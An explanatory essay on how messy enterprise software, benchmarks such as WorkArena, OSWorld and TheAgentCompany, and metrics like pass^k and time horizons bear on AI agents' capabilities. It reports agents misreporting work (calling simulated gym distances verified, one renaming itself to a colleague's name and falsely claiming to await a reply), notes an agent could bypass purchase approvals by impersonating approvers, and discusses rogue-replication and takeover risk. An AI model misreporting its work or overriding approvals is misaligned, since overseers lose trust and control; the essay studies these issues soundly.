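# Does the messiness of real enterprise software limit what autonomous agents can do?

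## What messy workplace software is and how agents are tested in it

Enterprise software is the software companies run on, such as office suites and systems for ticketing, customer records, accounting and human resources. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly reading the state of a computer system, choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result. Agents can finish long programming tasks in test environments that contain everything they need. But in a real office, the software has built up years of local rules and exceptions, documents contradict each other, and some important facts are known only to colleagues. Researchers call this messiness, and they disagree about how much it limits what agents can do.

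### A laptop order, step by step

Suppose a designer asks an agent for a new laptop, and the company handles such requests in ServiceNow, a platform for tickets and internal services. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a set of realistic ticketing tasks for agents, reports that ServiceNow had over 7,000 corporate customers in 2023. In principle, the job takes only a few steps. In *Explore fulfillment flows*, Salesforce's tutorial for its own product, the agent picks the matching item from a catalogue, asks the employee about the preferred device and the urgency, fills in the form, confirms the order and starts the approvals.

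The agent begins in the catalogue, which works like a web shop for staff. In a log in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), an agent took eight steps, including a return to the catalogue's home page, before it was ready to order six MacBook Pros. The larger risk is that the agent orders the wrong item. The designer needs a powerful graphics card but assumes that everyone knows this, so the agent, which doesn't know, orders the standard model.

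The agent then fills in the order form. ServiceNow's *Place a request* explains that the form may ask for the requester's name or location and the date the item is needed. On some hardware forms, the location field defaults to the location of whoever is logged in, according to ServiceNow's *Use a hardware asset request flow*. If the agent's account belongs to the Dublin office and the designer works in Lyon, the laptop goes to Dublin unless the agent changes the field. The software raises no error, because Dublin is a valid location. It shows a confirmation screen with an order number, which proves only that an order exists.

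People then have to approve the request. In ServiceNow's *Automated Test Framework use case*, an item that costs more than $1,000 triggers a request to an approval group. Once the group approves, a rule creates a separate record for each item in the order. Each record starts another workflow, which seeks approval from the head of the requester's department and then from the chief information officer. A rejection can end the process, according to ServiceNow's *Service Catalog request fulfillment* (2025). Approval chains differ between organisations. At Washington University in St. Louis, an equipment request goes to the requester's direct supervisor unless the cost centre has listed other approvers, according to WashU IT's *Service request approval process*. If the request costs money, it then goes to the cost-centre manager, whose name ServiceNow imports from Workday, a separate system.

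An agent can fail here by choosing the wrong cost centre or by waiting for a manager who is on leave. It could also bypass the approvals. ServiceNow's test script completes the whole approval chain by impersonating each approver and setting the approval records to "Approved". An agent with similar rights could do the same, and the laptop would arrive without anyone having approved the purchase.

After the last approval, the software creates a task for someone to order the laptop, and later another for someone to deliver it. The delivery date can also mislead an agent. ServiceNow's *Create a catalog workflow* (2025), which uses laptop requests as its example, warns that an expected time of two days means 48 hours. On a schedule of eight-hour workdays, that takes six days, or eight when the software adds a weekend. An agent that reads the "2" and promises the laptop in two days would then be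 promising it six days too early.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a ServiceNow test system in which assigning a piece of equipment can set off a chain of automatic changes. One workflow lowers a person's clearance by one level if that person holds more than three items. Another then takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the person now has. A designer who is assigned a new laptop could therefore lose a secure phone, while the agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

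### Seven kinds of messiness

Messiness covers the features of real workplaces that a tidy test leaves out. The most visible is the awkward interface. Drouin and colleagues point to forms on which some fields appear, disappear or become required depending on the value of others. For example, a user can't set an incident to "Resolved" without also filling in the resolution notes. The underlying text of a single ServiceNow page is also very long, at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

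Hidden workflows, which are automatic processes that change other records after an action without notifying whoever acted, are harder to spot. General knowledge of the platform helps only a little because, as Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, each organisation writes its own rules and revises them over time. An agent may learn that rejecting an approval sets a field to 99, then find a month later that it sets a different value. People also lose track of these workflows. In *Sourcing task creation for procurement before the RITMs approvals* (2024), a thread on a ServiceNow forum, a user asked why the software creates the purchasing task before anyone has approved the individual item, and another user reported the same problem a year later.

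Workplace documents can also be scattered and outdated. An old instruction often stays online next to its replacement, and the newest one is not always the right one to use. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an accident from the period when it was in force. A document may also hold the only description of the job. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) has two versions of each office task. One lists the steps in a chat message, while the other gives the agent a ticket and leaves the instructions in a company knowledge-base article. Records can also conflict. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an agent may update a customer's record but fail to add its comment to the matching ticket, so the two systems have different accounts of what happened.

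Some facts are not recorded in any system. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term "context" for information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a maintainer who remembers earlier bugs in the same package and guesses the cause of a new one. The designer's graphics card is another example. An agent can sometimes get such a fact by asking, if it realises that the fact is missing and knows whom to ask.

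Permissions and approvals add conditions unrelated to technical skill. According to Zhao and colleagues, a valid approval must cover the actual operation and its terms, come from someone with the authority to give it, and precede the action. A customer who says "please sort out my payments" has not approved a particular transfer, though the software may carry it out anyway.

When a step is irreversible, even a small error in it lasts. An agent can correct a draft order without consequence, but it cannot unsend an email, and a supplier may not take back an engraved laptop. METR rates tasks by sixteen "messiness factors", one of which is the chance of an irreversible mistake.

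The last kind is success that no program can check. A program can confirm that the database contains one laptop order, for the right person, with three approvals, but whether the laptop suits the designer's work is a matter of judgement. This kind is the hardest to study because a benchmark that scores agents automatically has to leave it out.

Friction is the drop in an agent's success rate caused by messiness. If an agent completes 80% of a set of tasks in their tidy versions and 55% in their messy versions, the friction is 25 percentage points. Measuring it properly requires testing both versions, because a low score on office tasks alone may only mean that the tasks are hard.

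### Giving an agent access and a score

The parts of the mess an agent encounters depend on how it accesses the software. A graphical interface consists of the screens, buttons and forms made for people. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists the actions a browser agent can take on ServiceNow, which include going to a page, clicking, filling in a field, selecting from a menu and taking a screenshot. A programming interface, or API, is a documented way for one program to send commands to another without using its screens. One API command specifying the person, the item and the address could replace those eight steps through the catalogue. A tool catalogue is a fixed list of ready-made operations offered to an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The one in *BizAgentBench* has 601 operations,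 which the agent has to discover through nine tools that are always available. An agent using an API or a tool catalogue avoids the awkward screens but still has to deal with the hidden workflows, old documents and approvals.

For a typical test, researchers build a copy of the workplace software and fill it with invented records. They then give the agent a task, which sometimes involves talking to a second language model that plays the customer or colleague. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), this simulated user reveals certain facts only when the agent asks for them. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the database, and the researchers reset everything before the next attempt.

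The simplest score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reached the required end state. If the agent orders the right laptop in 70 of 100 attempts, the success rate is 70%. Strict success counts only the attempts in which the agent reached that state without breaking any rule or causing a forbidden side effect. If the agent skipped a required approval in 10 of those 70 attempts, strict success is 60%.

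Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays a $60 bill, the balance drops to zero, and a later refund restores the reserve. A check of only the final balance would miss that the agent broke the rule. Detecting side effects requires checking more of the records. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) show a purchase that an agent put through twice. Its reply to the customer and the order of its actions were fine. The error was visible only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

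Companies also need to know whether an agent will do tomorrow what it did today. Repeat reliability, written pass^k, is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it as a counterpart to pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. When an agent has made n attempts at a task and succeeded in c of them, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

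C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Researchers then average over all tasks. Say the agent ordered the laptop correctly in three runs out of four. The four runs form six possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Two quite different agents can have the same success rate. Suppose one always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a success rate of 80%, but pass^3 is 80% for the first and about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) for the second. A company can give the first agent the eight tasks it solves and keep the other two for people, but it has to check everything the second agent does.

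Time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly by timing them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent has a two-hour time horizon if the curve gives it a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself may need only twenty minutes, because time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can run. Time horizons don't carry over directly to office jobs, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with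 little prior context could do in two hours.

### What a clean task looks like

A clean task is self-contained and fully specified, and a program can check its result. The standard coding version has a repository (the folder with a program's source code and its history), an issue (a written report of a fault) and a test suite (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of tasks like this.

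Say an online shop adds tax twice at checkout. The issue describes the fault and gives the correct amount. The agent searches the repository, finds the line, changes it and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again, and it can restore the old file with one command. Its failed attempts don't affect what customers pay. When the task is ordering a laptop, a wrong attempt leaves a real order behind, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a designer complains a week later, or may never be noticed.

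Clean tasks can be very difficult, and plenty of programming is messy. A maintainer choosing between a quick patch and a thorough repair has to know what the organisation cares about, which no test suite records. Coding and office work therefore both include clean and messy tasks, and comparing a coding score with an office score means comparing tasks that differ in several ways at once.

### The claim in its two forms

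The claim under test is that messiness limits what autonomous agents can do. People use it to support two different conclusions.

One view is that messiness limits the useful work agents can do. On this view, an agent that does well on clean tasks will disappoint in a company because it will miss some local rules and unwritten facts, and someone will have to check or redo its work.

The other is that messiness limits dangerous autonomy, meaning an agent's ability to carry out, without human help, a long chain of actions that harms outsiders or escapes its operators' control. METR reasoned this way in late 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One threat it considered was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people. METR judged this very unlikely for agents developed over the following six months, partly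 because of the gap between benchmark performance and capabilities in "the messy real world".

Messiness could limit useful work while doing little to limit dangerous autonomy, partly because the two require different levels of reliability. An office agent has to be right nearly every time, which is what pass^k measures, whereas an attacker may need to be right only once, which is closer to pass@k. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts is too unreliable to order a company's laptops, but someone who can run it 60 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes after the early failures. The last condition matters a great deal because a defended network, unlike a laptop catalogue, has people and software looking for intruders.

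Much of the mess also consists of obligations that an agent trying to cause harm can ignore. It does not need the department head's approval or the current version of the expenses policy, and it can leave other people's records in disorder. It may also be free to choose its target, while an office agent has to finish the ticket it is given. Its intermediate goals are often easy to check. For example, it can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it. For these reasons, researchers test harmful autonomy separately, often in a cyber range, which is a closed simulation of a company's computer network built to test attack and defence.

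Messiness can even increase the harm agents do by accident. An agent can do harm without showing much ability, for example by following an outdated instruction and deleting the wrong customer's records.

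## Arguments for and against a limit from messiness

The simplest argument for a limit is that messy software gives an agent more chances to fail. It adds both steps and ways to go wrong, and a mistake at any step of a long task can spoil the result. How much this matters depends largely on how often the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

### Errors that compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through n steps without an error is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore finishes a ten-step task without an error in about 90% of attempts, but a hundred-step task in only about 37%.

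The formula treats every error as fatal. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and its success rate over a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Recovery can therefore matter more than raw accuracy, since an agent that repaired nothing would have to make a tenth as many errors to do equally well.

Messiness makes it especially hard for agents to recover from mistakes, because it hides some and makes others impossible to undo. If an agent is still right 99% of the time at each step but now repairs only half of its errors, its success rate over a hundred steps falls from about 90% to about 61%. This friction of roughly 30 percentage points comes entirely from the lower repair rate.

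It is less clear how well agents recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond, they typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, and none of the responses fully removed the error.

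In the same paper, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These results can't be used to estimate the repair rate in the formula. Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, which leaves out the errors that agents caught in time. They also studied older systems, mostly answering questions in closed test environments, and used a language model to label the runs. METR's earlier comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggests that newer generations of models recover better from errors. An old version of GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs, against 2 of 32 for the later model o1. The researchers noticed that agents still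 struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information.

Agents seem to need outside feedback to find their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without such feedback. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and fixing their own errors than at recognising external ones, and proposes training them to recover from errors.

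Another remedy is to return the agent to an earlier state, which in *AgentRewind* (2026) raised success rates on long tasks with several models. This works less well in an office, where some steps can't be undone. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failures. In most of the others the plan was wrong, so the agent would have made the same mistake again.

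The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested it on 23,392 attempts by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it should have succeeded on about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to stick to a wrong idea. Average success across the models, however, fell less than simple compounding would suggest, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and rose slightly on the very longest. The compounding formula is therefore useful as a warning that agents fail more on longer tasks, but it predicts their success rates poorly.

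The two main ways to weaken the argument are to reduce the number of steps and to check each one. If each step has a 99% chance of success, replacing eight on-screen steps with one API command raises an agent's chance of placing an order without a mistake from 92% to 99%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the result in its title, achieved by splitting the task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. Without correction, an agent would need to make fewer than one error per million steps to have even odds of finishing without a mistake. But the task was a puzzle with fixed, known rules, so every step was easy to define. A job is much harder to split up when a hidden workflow can change the rules halfway through.

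A direct test would be to plant the same mistakes in tidy and messy versions of a task and count how many the agent repairs in each. If the counts are about the same, messiness adds little to the compounding of errors beyond the effect of the extra steps.

### A constant failure rate

Most tasks don't come with a list of steps, so researchers often measure their length in human working time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The agent's success rate on a task of length t is then

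S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% time horizon, or "half-life". This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's part of a job, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model implies that agents are highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than their time horizons. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Under the model, an agent with a half-life of 27 hours has a 99% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, so a company that needs 99% reliability would get much less from the agent than the 27-hour figure suggests.

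However, a constant failure rate doesn't quite fit the data. It implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas METR's 2025 paper found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long. Success therefore drops off faster on short tasks than the model predicts.

Ord has since changed his mind. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which the failure rate falls during a task. The formula becomes

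S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, but when k is below 1, an agent's risk of failing falls the longer it runs without failing. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people is about 0.37. A value of 0.7 would reproduce METR's ratio of one-fifth.

METR itself uses a different curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions. The horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β describes how steeply success falls with length. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the three curves give very different results:

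| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |

The last two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord finds that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

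This uncertainty matters for office work, which consists largely of short tasks. On a clean task that takes a person ten minutes, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail about 4 times in 1,000 if the failure rate were constant, but about 32 times in 1,000 if k were 0.6.

A falling failure rate can come from mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length, as Ord pointed out in his first paper, even if agents don't get more careful as they go. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the attempts still running later are mostly on easy ones. METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks near its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts per task would have produced all successes or all failures on only about 3% of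 tasks.

Most of GPT-5's failures near its horizon therefore came from something about particular tasks that made it fail every time, not from chance. In an office, a missing fact or an unfamiliar rule could cause the same consistent failure.

Agents may also fail at long tasks for reasons that have little to do with the number of steps. These tasks tend to be vaguer, so the agent has to judge what a good result would be. They may also require specialist knowledge that is hard to look up. An agent trained mostly on short tasks may do worse as the record of its own work grows, especially if that record is full of mistakes. It may also manage its time badly and persist with an approach that isn't working. Experiments could separate these explanations. A fuller brief should help if the problem is vagueness, and removing failed attempts from the record should help if the problem is the record.

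People's success rates also drop more slowly on long tasks than agents' do. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate had been constant over time, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he notes that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

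Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it protects against an AI takeover for now, but that the gap will close. Unreliability protects best against plans that would fail after a single unrepaired mistake, and much less against an attacker who can try again.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even an agent that never made a mistake would fail if it lacked a fact it needed. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, made this argument in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, written when the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour. Missing facts could explain why people still write their own emails, even though most emails take much less than an hour to write.

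Part of the answer is that time horizons depend on the type of task. If METR had measured chess instead of software, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Another part is reliability, and a third is that writing the reply is only a small part of answering an email. The essay's author went through his own inbox to see what an AI would have needed. To answer a message about a job, it would have needed to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would have needed to know what he and the sender had said in an earlier conversation.

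Some of this is easy to provide, such as access to a calendar. But giving an agent access to conversations would mean recording people at work, which raises privacy and security problems. Someone would also have to explain the user's preferences.

METR's 2025 paper gives a rough measure of how much knowing a project speeds up work on it. On a small set of coding jobs from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If that ratio held, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project. The sample is too small to rely on the exact range, and the ratio may be different in accounting or procurement.

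One reply is that context can be written down. New employees also lack it at first, but they learn it by reading old tickets, asking questions and remembering the answers. An agent could do the same if it had access to the archives and kept notes between tasks, and it could read far more of the archives than a person would.

This reply works well for stable facts that someone knows are important, such as which cost centre pays for design equipment. It works less well for unspoken requirements like the designer's graphics card, because the agent has to think to ask about them, and it would save people little time if it asked about everything.

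Researchers could test how much context matters by giving one group of agents a written list of what experienced colleagues know and another group only the ticket. If the list closes most of the performance gap with an experienced employee, the obstacle is the work of collecting and updating that information. If the gap remains, the agents have trouble using what they know, and giving them more documents won't help.

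### Training on work that a program can check

Another argument is that current training methods favour clean tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The scoring must be quick, cheap and accurate, as it is for code and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

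METR included some tasks of this kind in its latest tests. When it asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their own project on open-ended work, they had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

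This evidence shows that models do worse on some kinds of task, but it doesn't establish that work in office software is one of them. Designing an evaluation is closer to research than to processing an expense claim. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Training on checkable work may partly carry over to these tasks, or developers may have found other ways to train for judgement.

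Programs can also, in principle, check how agents handle much of the mess in enterprise software, including approvals and side effects, so AI developers can build copies of workplaces and train agents in them. However, the quality of this training depends on the quality of the checks. If a program checks only the end state, an agent can learn that it won't be penalized for breaking rules along the way.

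The argument is strongest for work that only people can judge and for consequences that take months to appear. It could also hold for local rules, if an agent learns the workflows of the company it trained on and then meets different ones. A good test would train an agent in copies of several workplaces and then move it to a company with unfamiliar rules. Poor results there would mean it had memorised particular workplaces. If it followed the new rules but still chose unsuitable laptops, the likely cause would be that its training didn't score judgement.

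### The pace of organisational change

The last argument would apply even if agents became excellent at all of this. Kapoor and colleagues consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

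Even an agent that fills in forms well can't place the laptop order until the IT department gives it an account, the finance department decides how much it may spend, and someone takes responsibility for its mistakes.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. They attribute this belief to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They think people who identify a bottleneck should ask how to widen it, for example by making drug testing faster.

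A company can apply the same thinking to its software by giving agents an API, writing down its exceptions and removing approvals that serve no purpose. Another reply is that a capable enough agent would make this reorganisation unnecessary. If it can use the same screens, read the same documents and ask the same colleagues as a person, a company can add it to an existing team without changing anything else.

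This argument differs from the others because it concerns how much work agents are given, rather than how much they could do. A slow procurement department doesn't lower an agent's success rate in a test. Slow adoption can limit accidental harm, since an agent without an account can't delete anyone's records, but it does little to stop an intruder.

The argument would look weaker if companies got much more finished work out of each new model without changing anything else. Kapoor and colleagues would have the better explanation if the gains went mainly to companies that had also rewritten their procedures, while others gained little from the same model.

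## Benchmarks built on copies of workplace software

The most direct way to measure how often agents finish office work is to test them on a copy of the software, where a wrong order or a deleted record harms nobody. The best scores from 2026 range from about half of the tasks on some benchmarks to nine in ten on others, partly because the builders chose and graded their tasks differently.

### How a copy works

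Some benchmarks run on the real product. WorkArena uses ServiceNow's developer instances, which are working versions of the platform that ServiceNow hosts and offers free to developers. For WorkArena++, Boisvert and colleagues install the same settings, page layouts and knowledge-base articles on each instance. For other benchmarks, the builders write a simpler substitute. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) uses an invented company with 75 employees, 12 departments and 22 teams, and an agent can read and change the company's records only through ready-made operations.

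Each OfficePrism task fills the copy with the company's staff list and the records of one business function, such as procurement or human resources, for a total of 4,701 to 17,126 records. A language model received a sample of these records, along with the company's rules and tools. It then wrote a ticket in Chinese, as well as a hidden sequence of operations that should complete it and the reply that the employee should get. In one ticket, an employee asks for an out-of-office message on the email account of the design department's head. The agent has to look up the department, identify its head, find that person's main account and change the setting.

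The builders also have to check that each task is possible. Liu and colleagues ran each hidden sequence in the invented company and discarded the task if any step failed. Boisvert and colleagues wrote their solutions by hand as scripts that click through the website.

In WorkArena, the checking program reads the database and any page the agent still has open, then gives a score of 1 or 0, regardless of the steps the agent took. Liu and colleagues also have a language model judge the agent's reply, because the database can be correct even when the agent gives an employee the wrong answer. Their comparison of related work lists no check of the database for CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark on managing customer records.

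WorkArena++ creates a new user account for each task and deletes it afterwards, so an agent that hides a column in a list doesn't confuse the next agent. This makes the scores comparable, but it also means that agents never have to deal with mistakes left by earlier agents, as they would in a company.

### Forms and tickets in ServiceNow

WorkArena has 33 kinds of task, each a single operation such as sorting a list or filling in a form from a list of values. WorkArena++ combines operations like these into 341 longer workflows. Each workflow comes in two versions, one with the steps in a chat message and the other with the steps in a knowledge-base article, making 682 tasks in total.

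In one workflow, the agent works in an IT department and receives a ticket about low stock. It has to read a dashboard to find the items below a threshold, reorder each up to a minimum quantity and close the ticket. In another, it chooses investments that give the best return within a budget. In 104 of the tasks, the request is impossible, for example because the form lacks a field the request mentions. The agent succeeds at these by reporting that the request is impossible, and in some it also has to give the reason.

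Fifteen volunteers attempted 98 of the tasks and completed 93.9%. Most had little or no experience with ServiceNow. They prepared by watching a 15-minute video and exploring the platform for another 15 minutes. Their success rate was the same for both versions of the workflows, so having to look up the instructions made no visible difference in this small sample.

The first agents did far worse than recent ones. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the WorkArena tasks, 3.0% of the WorkArena++ tasks with listed steps, and none of the WorkArena++ tasks that began with a ticket. A version that also received screenshots completed 3.8% of the tasks with listed steps. The number of steps could account for most of the drop between the two benchmarks, because errors compound. An agent with a 42.7% chance of completing each of four operations would complete all four 3.3% of the time. But the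 longer workflows also require planning and arithmetic.

Comparing the two versions of each workflow could in principle measure how much scattered instructions lower an agent's score. GPT-4o's results can't show this because it scored close to zero even when given the steps directly, which left little room for a drop.

The failed runs had more to do with the interface. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 left tabs and folded sections unopened, tried to click buttons that didn't exist, and repeated actions that had not changed the page. They sometimes continued as if they had made progress when nothing had happened. Part of the problem was the experimental set-up, which limited the agents to 50 steps and GPT-4o to 40,000 tokens of input at a time. When the description of a page was too long, the researchers cut off the end, which may have removed the button the agent needed.

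### A small firm with colleagues to ask

TheAgentCompany adds simulated colleagues, played by language models. The benchmark simulates a software firm that runs GitLab for code, OwnCloud for documents, Plane for project management and Rocket.Chat for messages. Its 175 tasks cover software engineering, project management, human resources, finance and administration, according to *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the benchmark to finance. The agent can browse the firm's sites, run commands, write code and message its colleagues.

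An agent might have to find a PDF form in OwnCloud, ask a simulated colleague for a missing detail, complete the form and update an issue in Plane. Because the agent can ask questions, the benchmark better matches the case of the designer's laptop, where only a person knows the decisive fact. The simulated colleague is probably more helpful than a real one, who might be busy or misremember.

TheAgentCompany divides each task into checkpoints, such as finding the right file or contacting the right person. Programs check some of them and language models check others. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it reaches and completes the task only if it reaches all of them.

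In the first published comparison, from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did best of seven models, completing 24% of the tasks and scoring about 34% with partial credit. Partial credit on the other 76% of tasks added only about ten points, so most of its failures earned little credit. Scores fell most steeply on long tasks and on business, finance and administrative work. The result is out of date, because Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger models.

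Milsom later added customer-management software to the firm and wrote twelve assistant tasks from wealth management, each in a vague version and a more detailed one. To prepare a summary of a client's net worth, for example, an agent has to find the right records, calculate the total and deliver the result in the required form. Agents struggled more with finding files, saving them in the right place and delivering them than with the arithmetic. They generally did better on the detailed versions. Milsom mainly tested one agent configuration on a small set of invented data, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that missing context is a large part of the problem.

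### Desktop and office programs

OSWorld tests a broader skill, using a computer through its screen. It has 369 tasks on a desktop running the Ubuntu operating system, according to gentic.news, and they involve files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings. A typical task would be to sort a spreadsheet and save a copy in another format. A program then checks the outcome on the machine, and the score is the share of tasks that passed.

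OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, made more than 300 fixes to the original OSWorld benchmark from 2024. Its maintainers run agents themselves under consistent settings, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026). Eight tasks need a manually configured Google Drive account, so a 361-task version omits them.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' results. On 28 July 2025, the best single model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with 43.9%. On 1 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 reached 83.4%. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that can write code as well as use the screen, has the highest score, 90.2%.

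People scored 72.4%, according to gentic.news, and single models passed that figure in April 2026. The comparison slightly favors the models, because people were tested on the original tasks, before the corrections, and might also do better on the corrected version.

An OSWorld score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as the agent, and OSWorld results support this. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% as a plain model with 100 steps. The same model scored 56.0% in a framework called Agent S2.5, so some failures that looked like limits of the model were evidently due to the harness.

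Scores also depend on how many steps and attempts an agent is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A later framework, Agent S3, scored 62.6% with GPT-5 when it made one attempt per task, and 69.9% when it selected from ten attempts. In a real office, an agent usually can't place an order ten times and keep the best attempt. Most entries also come from a single run, so a lead of one or two points is little evidence that one agent is better.

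Progress has slowed near the top of the scale. R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's own documents, reports scores of 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 85.0% for its successor, Claude Mythos 5. A simple explanation is that few sound tasks remain unsolved, which is one reason to look at a harder test.

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on long workflows that cross websites and professional desktop programs, and it gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated in early September, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%.

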